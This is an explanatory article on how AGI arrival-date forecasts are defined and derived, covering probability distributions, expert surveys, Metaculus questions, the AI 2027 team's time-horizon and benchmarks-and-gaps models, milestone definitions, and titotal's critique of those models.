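# Most likely arrival dates for AGI: how they are defined, derived and tested

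## What a forecast of AGI's arrival date consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, though forecasters define it differently. Nobody knows when such a system will exist, so a careful forecast spreads probability over many possible dates. The public mostly hears one year from that spread, and different ways of choosing it can give different years. For example, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is named after the year in which its authors thought AGI was most likely to arrive. The dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of existing were later, by four years for one of them.

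*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story. It starts in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants and follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research during 2027 and far surpass human ability by early 2028. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, released it on 3 April 2025. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it for style. Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, also wrote most of the argument about dates that accompanied the story.

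When the team began its first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). By publication he had moved that date to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander explained at launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that they kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly that one future in five would go as fast or faster.

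Few readers took it that way. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's front page explaining the difference between their most likely year and their 50% dates. Two months later they were still correcting newspapers that had compared the old most likely year with a new number of a different kind. Lifland is relaxed about the wording. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that the team tried to depict what it thought most likely, and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

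### The distribution behind the date

An arrival distribution gives a probability to each possible arrival date of a stated milestone, and to the possibility that it never arrives. The numbers below are invented, but the distribution's shape, an early hump followed by a long thin tail, is common among AGI forecasts.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Cumulative probability | Chance in this period if AGI has not come before it |
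|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Year 2 | 18% | 28% | 20% |
| Year 3 | 14% | 42% | 19% |
| Year 4 | 10% | 52% | 17% |
| Year 5 | 8% | 60% | 17% |
| Years 6–10 | 16% | 76% | 40% |
| Years 11–30 | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| Years 31–70 | 7% | 95% | 58% |
| Never | 5% | | |

The mode is the most probable single year, here year 2. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here some time in year 4. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability. This distribution has no mean, because "never" has no date to average. If "never" is left out and the probability for each longer period is spread evenly across its years, the mean is about nine years away. Moving the 7% in the last dated row a hundred years later would raise the mean by more than seven years without changing the mode or the median. This sensitivity is probably one reason AGI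 forecasters seldom quote the mean.

The cumulative column helps explain the puzzle about *AI 2027*. AGI has only a 28% chance of arriving by the end of year 2, the most likely year. So a forecaster with this distribution can name year 2 as the most likely and still be 72% confident that it will end without AGI. Real forecasts look like this too. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a distribution that Kokotajlo published later, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median is 2030.

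Percentiles come from the same column. The 10th percentile is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 10%, which in the table is the end of year 1, and the 90th falls in year 42. Forecasters often report the range between the two as an 80% interval, which leaves a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it. Kokotajlo's interval in Ord's example runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

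It is easy to lose the "never" row. One can split a forecast into two questions, first whether AGI will come before some distant date and then when it will come if it does. Suppose, to invent another case, that someone gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, and 2050 as the median year *if* it does. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then half of 80%, or 40%. That person's overall median is therefore later than 2050, although 2050 is the figure a headline would carry. (The multiplication is only rough for a whole panel, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.)

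The last column of the table gives the hazard, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a period if it has not arrived earlier. If two years pass without AGI, the forecaster crosses out the first two rows, which leaves 72% of the original probability. Year 3's share of that is 14 out of 72, or 19%. The hazard changes little between year 2 and year 5, while the plain probability of arrival drops by more than half. Most of that drop occurs because AGI is more likely to have arrived already by year 5, not because it becomes harder to build. If the hazard were fixed at 10% every year, the probabilities for the first three years would be 10%, 9% and 8.1%. The next year would always be the most likely one, but the median would be in year 7.

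Some forecasters start from the hazard and derive the rest of the forecast from it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a model of this sort by the researcher Tom Davidson. The model starts from Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not happened in N trials has a chance of 1/(N + 2) of happening in the next one. If the trials are years and the count starts in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth founded the field of AI, then 65 failures by the end of 2021 give a chance of 1/67, about 1.5%, for 2022. Each further year without AGI lowers the chance slightly. The cumulative probability is one minus the product of each year's chance of *no* AGI. For 2022 to 2036 the product is 66/81, so the chance that AGI arrives by 2036 is about 19%.

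Davidson rejected that figure because the unmodified rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year, which is absurd for such an ambitious technology. He replaced the starting value with a much lower one based on the record of other technologies and mathematical conjectures. He also tried counting trials by computing power and research effort as well as by years, and arrived at a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. His method does not use evidence of how capable AI systems have become, which he lists among its weaknesses.

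### Where the probabilities come from

Four common sources of arrival distributions are expert surveys, forecasting platforms, the judgement of individuals and explicit models such as Davidson's.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, a milestone well short of AGI. The median expert gave a 50% chance of 2030 or earlier, while the public's median was 2037. Surveys reach people who know the technology but may not be skilled at putting probabilities on dates. Respondents can be asked how likely a milestone is by a given year, or by what year it reaches a given probability. Both questions concern the same cumulative curve, so the answers should agree, but in a 2023 survey of AI academics they disagreed badly, according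 to Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) in *AI Futures Model*. Researchers have also expected progress to be slower than it was. In 2022 they expected AI to manage simple Python code only around 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it, and the site combines the entries. Metaculus's AGI question had nearly 2,000 responses in February 2026, when the combined forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Metaculus forecasters have done well on near-term politics and economics, but it is unclear how much of that skill carries over to an event with no precedent. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the question attracts people unusually interested in AI.

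The AI Futures Model, which the *AI 2027* team released in December 2025, turns assumptions about computing power, research and automation into dates. A user who is unsure of an input gives it a range. The program then runs many times, drawing a value from each range, and each run produces an arrival date (or none). Those dates make up the distribution. A critic can see and change each assumption, which makes the model more objective than a survey in that respect. But only some of the inputs rest on data, and the team describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

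Ord's forecast is his own judgement rather than the output of a formula. He gives a median of 2038, and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His main argument for such a wide interval is that well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow one would mean treating most of them as very unlikely to be right.

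The four sources influence one another, since survey respondents read models and modellers look at surveys, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI compared model-based and judgement-based forecasts in a review whose figures, from 2022 and 2023, are now out of date. When its staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, the median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. The reviewers inferred that people's overall views drew on a good deal of information or reasoning that none of the models included. The weights also depended on judgement. One staff member gave 76% of the weight among models to a single report, and another gave the same report 42%.

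### What a model gives and what a forecaster believes

The date a model produces can differ from the date its maker believes, as the forecast published alongside *AI 2027* shows. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two models to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is roughly an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler model extends a trend in what METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls the time horizon.

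A time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs for the task. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds, on average, at 80% of tasks that take such a person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic used this value for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their starting point. Human time is used here as a measure of a task's difficulty, and the AI itself may finish a 15-minute task in two minutes. A time horizon needs to be stated with its success rate because the same AI has a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%.

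With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon model put the median for the superhuman coder in 2027. The second model, which started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added up the time needed to close the remaining gaps to real work, put it in 2028. Lifland's own median, which he calls his all-things-considered forecast, was 2030. It gave some weight to the possibility that the models were flawed or lacked important factors, and some to other rules of thumb, most of which pointed to later dates. Jurkovic, whose inputs gave 2027 in both models, moved his final median only to 2028.

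Such an adjustment may be more than a hunch. Lifland could not say in advance what was wrong with his models, only that something probably was. In December 2025 a note on the forecast disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development. The error had shifted one model's median by about nine months. This is only one case, but it is the sort of mistake he was allowing for.

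The correction can also make the date earlier. With the December 2025 model, Lifland again moved his coding date later, from late 2030 to mid-2032. But his median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, which he expects to speed up the later stages. Kokotajlo mostly relied on the model over his own feeling that full coding automation was less than five years away. Two people using the same model can therefore publish different years because they trust it to different degrees.

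An all-things-considered forecast may still carry conditions. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) likewise gives dates that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely can accept every number in such a forecast and still expect AGI later than its median.

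## Definitions of AGI that forecasters can use

Before forecasters can predict when AGI will arrive, they have to decide what would count as AGI, and the term "general intelligence" leaves that open. AI systems improve unevenly. One may beat most mathematicians at proofs but fail at a task office workers find easy, and people could argue for years about whether such a system is general. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* assesses Anthropic's forecast of what the company calls "powerful AI". Anthropic's descriptions left unclear what this AI was supposed to be able to automate, so the author first had to infer it, and invited corrections.

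A usable milestone is narrower than the everyday idea of AGI. It specifies particular work or a particular test, which at least lets two people disagree about the same event. Kokotajlo and colleagues have mostly replaced the term AGI with a series of more precise milestones, but keep it for when they want to "vaguely gesture at this whole bundle of concepts".

"Narrowly defined AGI" is a safer label than "narrow AGI" for a milestone that counts as AGI in a forecast but is limited to certain work, conditions or tests. "Narrow AGI" has no settled meaning. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats narrow and general as opposites, so in its terms a narrow AGI would be a contradiction. The blogger Zvi writes of an AI that can "narrowly take over AI research", where "narrowly" describes what the AI does. In "narrowly defined AGI", only the definition has to be narrow,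 and a system that meets it might be very general or hardly general at all.

### From coding to all cognitive work

*AI 2027* limits its earlier milestones to certain kinds of work. The superhuman coder (SC), the milestone of the original forecast, covers only the coding involved in AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic exclude deciding which experiments are worth running. To reach the milestone, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing its tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

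The speed and price requirements affect the forecast date, because an AI that only matches the best engineer's coding ability, speed and price is not yet a superhuman coder. In their time-horizon model, Lifland and Jurkovic added a median of four months for the extra speed and lower price, with an 80% interval from two weeks to two and a half years. A critique, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, argues that the price of AI output will fall about tenfold a year, not fiftyfold as the original forecast assumed. The slower fall would raise the time needed to meet these requirements from about four months to nearly 15.

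In December 2025 the team adopted the automated coder (AC), which has a weaker efficiency requirement, as its main coding milestone. The table shows the resulting chain of milestones in Kokotajlo and colleagues' order. They use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | The more precise version |
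|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Working alone, it is as productive as the company's human coders without AI, and it uses at most 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Fully automate AI research and development | It qualifies as an AC, and its research taste equals that of a human research staff all as skilled as the top researcher, using 1% of the computing power |
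| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Surpass the company's top researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median researcher | It meets the AC requirements and keeps within the SAR's computing limits |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US. It can do any 10% of them at once with half the country's AI computing power |
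| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Surpass the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | With the same resources and preparation, it could do 95% of remote jobs at that higher standard |

The team asks what each AI could do if it appeared in the present day, because the standard might otherwise rise as human researchers got better tools.

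The team also describes AC and SAR in terms of choices a company would make. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which a company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

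Both choices compare AI without people to people without AI, and leave open whether people and AI together would do better still. A company could have an AC and get more done by keeping its engineers, so anyone waiting for mass layoffs as the sign of AC might recognize it years late. Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe SAR as making all human researchers obsolete, which seems a little stronger than the definition requires.

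Dates from the team's different publications can be hard to compare because a milestone's definition can change while its name stays the same. In the team's earlier work, an SAR had to match the company's best researchers as if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Since December 2025, it has only had to match the best researchers. The team also moved from SC to AC, which is an earlier milestone. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave late 2030 for AC and December 2031 for SC. Comparing an old SC date with a new AC date therefore understates how much later the forecast became by about a year.

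TED-AI covers only jobs that people can do remotely, which excludes plumbing and surgery. The AI Futures Project now uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI in its tables of forecasts. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues described it as AI that can automate *all* white-collar work, but the precise definition leaves out 5% of remote jobs. The difference could matter if a few occupations are especially hard to automate.

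The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as an AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 90th percentile is an easier standard than "top human experts", but the word "every" means that one difficult occupation can delay the milestone. The institute's expert panel gives a median date of 2050, assuming that AGI comes before 2100. That date is for this demanding definition, not for AI that transforms most office work.

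Forecasters also have to estimate how far apart these milestones are. If AI that automates AI research speeds up progress enormously, the later milestones could all arrive within months of each other, and the choice among them would hardly affect the predicted year. Lifland and colleagues now lean toward this view. They expect SAR in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. But in some runs of their model, the acceleration fades after SAR, and ASI arrives only after computing power grows further. Zvi uses "superintelligence" for both SAR and TED-AI, while the AI Futures Project reserves the word for ASI. The looser usage matters little if the milestones arrive together, but if they don't, two people who both predict superintelligence in 2027 may be predicting quite different things.

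### Tests that an AI can pass

An outsider has little chance of observing an SAR directly, since it would first exist inside a company. A public test avoids this problem. The best-known example is Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI". In its early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the question requires a single system that can do all of the following, each of which a typical college-educated person could easily manage:

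- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize, for which a program must pass as human in typed conversation
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
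- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified", to rule out four separate programs under one name. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress while it plays. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or when its developers state confidently and credibly that it meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The official date is the day the system and its abilities become public, which could be some time after they first exist.

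A second Metaculus question, the source of the February 2026 forecast mentioned earlier, asks about the "first general AI system". Its conditions include a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, competence on questions from many fields, interview-level programming and the robotic skill to assemble a model car. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict in requiring robotics, which lags behind other AI, because an AI that could do most remote work might fail by being unable to assemble the car. It also considers the definition too lax, because none of the conditions involves long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

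In late October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system. The two questions draw similar numbers of forecasters, so most of this gap of more than three years probably comes from the different conditions an AI must meet in each question.

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record on shorter-term questions, defined AGI by a single adversarial Turing test. AGI arrives when someone develops a system that can pass this test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. The test is adversarial because the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI and the human participants try to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Unlike the Metaculus questions,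 this definition doesn't require a public announcement.

Samotsvety saw a weakness in its own definition, because judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable, perhaps through some trivial oddity. It therefore told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition and ignore awkward edge cases. This is sensible, but it means the eight respondents may not have had exactly the same event in mind. The years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041.

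Even careful readers can miss differences between definitions. In its comparison of forecasts, 80,000 Hours lists the Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasts under the same four-part definition, which includes robotics, but Samotsvety's definition includes only the Turing test.

### How far wording can move a date

The most extreme example of how the definition changes the forecast is a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that full automation of all human occupations would be possible by 2116. A newspaper could have reported either year as the date when researchers expect AGI.

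The 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, which people might want to keep for humans, but that wouldn't justify the gap, because the question was whether occupations would become fully *automatable*, not whether anyone would want to automate them. The other explanation that 80,000 Hours offers, that respondents did not think carefully, fits better with another odd result. The median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, four years before the date at which machines were supposed to have an even chance of beating people at everything, presumably including AI research.

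A later AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the 50% year for "high-level machine intelligence", its name for the all-tasks milestone. This figure is comparable with the earlier estimate of 2047. Comparing it with 2116, which was for a different milestone, would wrongly suggest that the expected date had moved 74 years closer.

Economic definitions can push a date back further because they add requirements about price and sometimes adoption. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* for a contest that defined AGI roughly as AI that people could "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less. They split its arrival into ten steps, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the probabilities.

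| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
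| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The three steps about running costs, robots, and the production of chips and power are there mainly because the definition covers affordable AI for nearly all work, including physical work. Multiplying the probabilities of the remaining steps gives about 9%, more than twenty times the result for all the steps. This calculation is rough because the later estimates are conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. But it suggests that someone could accept most of the paper's estimates about technology and politics and still see a serious possibility of AGI by 2043 that is expensive and limited to work on a computer.

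The contest's judges had written the definition, and their own probabilities ran from about 10% to 45%. That disagreement is partly about the facts and probably partly about wording again. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the definition to require that the systems already be in large-scale use by 2043, which "can be trained" does not obviously imply.

People also disagree when they use the same definition. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on political questions, used Metaculus's definition of general AI and gave a 25% chance of it by 2048. In February 2026 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance by 2029, 19 years earlier. Most of the difference presumably comes from who was answering and from the years between the two forecasts, which included the release of ChatGPT.

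### When a test gives an unclear answer

A definition based on a test can prove imprecise once an AI gets close to passing. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for it on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

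Suppose a forecaster had defined AGI in advance as AI that matches people on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would have met the definition with one harness and clearly missed it with the other, and the forecaster might not have thought to specify which to use. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, and the foundation treats its lower score as the comparable one. But the higher score seems more relevant if the question is what AI can do with the best available support. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI. Forecasters also face the difficulty that passing a test people find easy need not show that a system is general, though failing it may show that it is not.

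At the end of August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was 19 April 2027. By late July 2026, the median had moved sixteen months later, to 23 August 2028, although benchmark scores had kept rising.

Part of the explanation is that two of the four conditions, the Winograd schemas and the SAT, are standard written tests, and better scores stop mattering once an AI has passed. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that GPT-3 met the Winograd condition and GPT-4 met the SAT condition. Mollick also counted the Turing test as met by GPT-4.5, which left only the Atari game.

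The Turing test may be harder to settle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the clause as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, so a chatbot that fools casual judges might not qualify. Progress in coding or advanced mathematics does little to meet whichever condition is the obstacle. AI companies also have little commercial reason to arrange a demonstration with an old video game, so the forecast date depends partly on whether anyone arranges one.

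The passage of time explains at least as much. In August 2025 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. A forecaster who held this distribution and learned over the next eleven months only that the question was still open would rule out the dates that had passed. With probability spread evenly between the published points, this moves the median to around the middle of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was almost a year earlier, so forecasters may well have become more optimistic about AI even though their date moved later. By late October the median was back in September 2027.

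### Whether restricted milestones are worth using

A restricted milestone is most useful when it matches the reason for asking. Someone worried about AI taking over its own development should care about SAR, because research could speed up sharply at that point whether or not the AI can do other kinds of work. Someone planning for the job market would learn more from TED-AI or from a definition that includes a price. The term "AGI", without further detail, is not very useful to either of them. A restricted milestone also makes a forecast testable. If Metaculus's four conditions remain unmet in 2035, a forecaster who was confident they would be met in 2027 cannot easily claim that a weaker kind of AGI had arrived.

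An AI can meet a restricted definition without being general. A developer could probably train one language model specifically on exam problems, pronoun puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge*. This single system could talk about what it was doing but might be mediocre at everything else. The coding milestones have a similar gap. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first SC to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, but the definition doesn't require it, so an AI that could write any program but couldn't tell which programs were worth writing would still count.

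AC and SAR are less artificial than tests because they refer to real work, but outsiders cannot see what a company would prefer. The company may not know either, since it can keep both its engineers and its AI and will probably never have to choose between all of one and all of the other. People may therefore disagree for months about whether AC has arrived, even if they accept the definition and have the same public evidence.

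Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research, and these are still imprecise. The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

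## How models produce a distribution of dates

The two models released with *AI 2027* and the later AI Futures Model all produce a distribution by Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from the forecaster's ranges. If the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in 2029 in 12% of the runs, the model's probability for 2029 is 12%.

The shape of the distribution comes entirely from the ranges and the formula that connects them, and the random draws add no information about AI.

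### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and counts how many times that horizon must double before an AI qualifies as an SC. Jurkovic estimated the required horizon at a month and a half of working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Lifland's estimate was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought an SC would need to handle six-month projects in real work, but he required a much longer horizon on METR's scale because METR's test tasks differ from real work and the people METR timed were not the best in the field.

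The forecasters chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9 months. METR had found a doubling time of about 7 months from 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024, though the 3.5-month figure was based on few data points.

They were also unsure whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The remaining 10% went to a slowing trend. The choice of trend greatly changes the wait from March 2025, calculated with the middle value of each range.

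| How the doubling time changes | Lifland's threshold, 10 years (16.3 doublings) | Jurkovic's threshold, 1.5 months (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4.5 months | 73 months | 45 months |
| Shrinks by 10% each time | 37 months | 29 months |
| Grows by 10% each time | 168 months | 71 months |

With Lifland's threshold the three rows end in 2031, 2028 and 2039.

The model then adds time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about a month because companies' internal systems are better than their released ones. The last step accounts for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland estimated that an SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. He and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which an SC would not speed up, so overall progress would be about 4.75 times as fast. The speed-up grows gradually before the SC arrives.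 The months in the table are therefore months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the later ones take less than a calendar month each. Because of this feedback and the superexponential runs, Lifland's median was August 2027, whereas steady doubling alone would have given 2031.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second model, benchmarks-and-gaps. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the median human expert scored 0.66 after eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best human would average about 1.5. An S-shaped curve fitted to past AI scores, with an assumed ceiling of around 2, reached that level in 2026. The forecasters then set their own ranges for that date, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

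An AI with that score would still fall short of doing the job of an engineer at an AI company. The model lists the remaining gaps and estimates how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each one. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives medians in months, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | FutureSearch |
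|---|---|---|
| To finish projects that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| To work in very large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| To work from vague instructions, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| To handle several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| To do the specialised work of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
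| To do all this fast and cheaply | 6.9 (1–48) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

Lifland's medians add up to about 42 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. The biggest disagreement is over vague instructions. RE-Bench lets an AI check its score at any time, and FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An AI that relies so heavily on checking its score may struggle with work that has no score.

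These estimates depend heavily on judgement. For large codebases, Lifland guessed that the increase in size was equivalent to two doublings of the time horizon, at about three months each. He halved the resulting six months because the tasks would not get harder in other ways, and then made the range six times wider in each direction.

The program draws a size for every gap, adds the sizes, and applies the speed-up from AI research. It also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, on the assumption that investment cannot keep rising as fast. Lifland's median was December 2028, and the FutureSearch forecasters' median was in 2032.

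### Where the long tail comes from

In the time-horizon model, Lifland's 10th percentile was less than two years before his median, while his 90th, in 2039, was more than eleven years after it. Most of this asymmetry arises because the forecasters used lognormal distributions, which are symmetrical in ratios. For example, the interval for the codebase gap runs from a sixth of the median to six times the median, so its low end is two and a half months shorter than the median and its high end is 15 months longer.

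The inputs also multiply one another's effects. At the low ends of Lifland's ranges, a doubling time of 2.5 months and a required horizon of one month give a wait of about 23 months if growth is exponential. At the high ends, a doubling time of 9 months and a required horizon of 1,200 years give 209 months, or over 17 years. If each doubling also takes 10% longer than the last, the wait is about 61 years. Few runs combine such extreme values, but those that do give much later dates than the rest, and no early dates can balance them because no run can put the SC's arrival in the past.

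In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the forecasters assumed that the gaps are correlated, so a run with one large gap tends to have others. The slowdown in computing power then delays only the runs that reach 2029 without an SC. A 10% chance of arrival after 2050 in such a model therefore comes mostly from wide ranges, and need not reflect any particular view about AI research in the 2050s.

### titotal's critique and the corrections

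In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of both models. The *AI 2027* team paid $500 for the errors the critique identified and answered in detail late that year in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

The main dispute is over the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by about December 2028, whatever its starting length. Even an AI that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would pass every threshold by then, which titotal took as a sign that something was wrong with the curve.

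The team replied that the nanosecond example should also have used a much longer initial doubling time, because they think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. That change would move the whole curve later. The reply answers the example, but it does not support the figure of 10%. With 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months rather than 45. The original model included no uncertainty about the 10%, and Lifland replaced it with a range in May 2025.

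The team has two arguments for expecting some acceleration. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. The second is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more scattered bits of knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires more skill at planning and correcting mistakes, which carries over between projects.

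The first argument implies at most that growth must *eventually* be faster than exponential, which could happen after the SC has arrived. Lifland guessed that the effect would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what they implied for the curve, he found the curve too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. The team admitted that its thinking in April had been underdeveloped, but concluded that the 45% weight on superexponential growth had been too low.

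titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. It did not match well. The superexponential curve was a poor fit to METR's earlier measurements, and the model implied that AI assistance had once made research slower than no assistance at all. Much of this came from the programming error that the team later disclosed. Halfway to an SC, the speed-up in algorithmic progress was supposed to be 1.87 times, but the code produced 3.06. With the error fixed, the superexponential curve fits the past much better and the exponential curve fits the earliest points worse. The team said that the good fit was partly luck, since it had not run the test before publishing.

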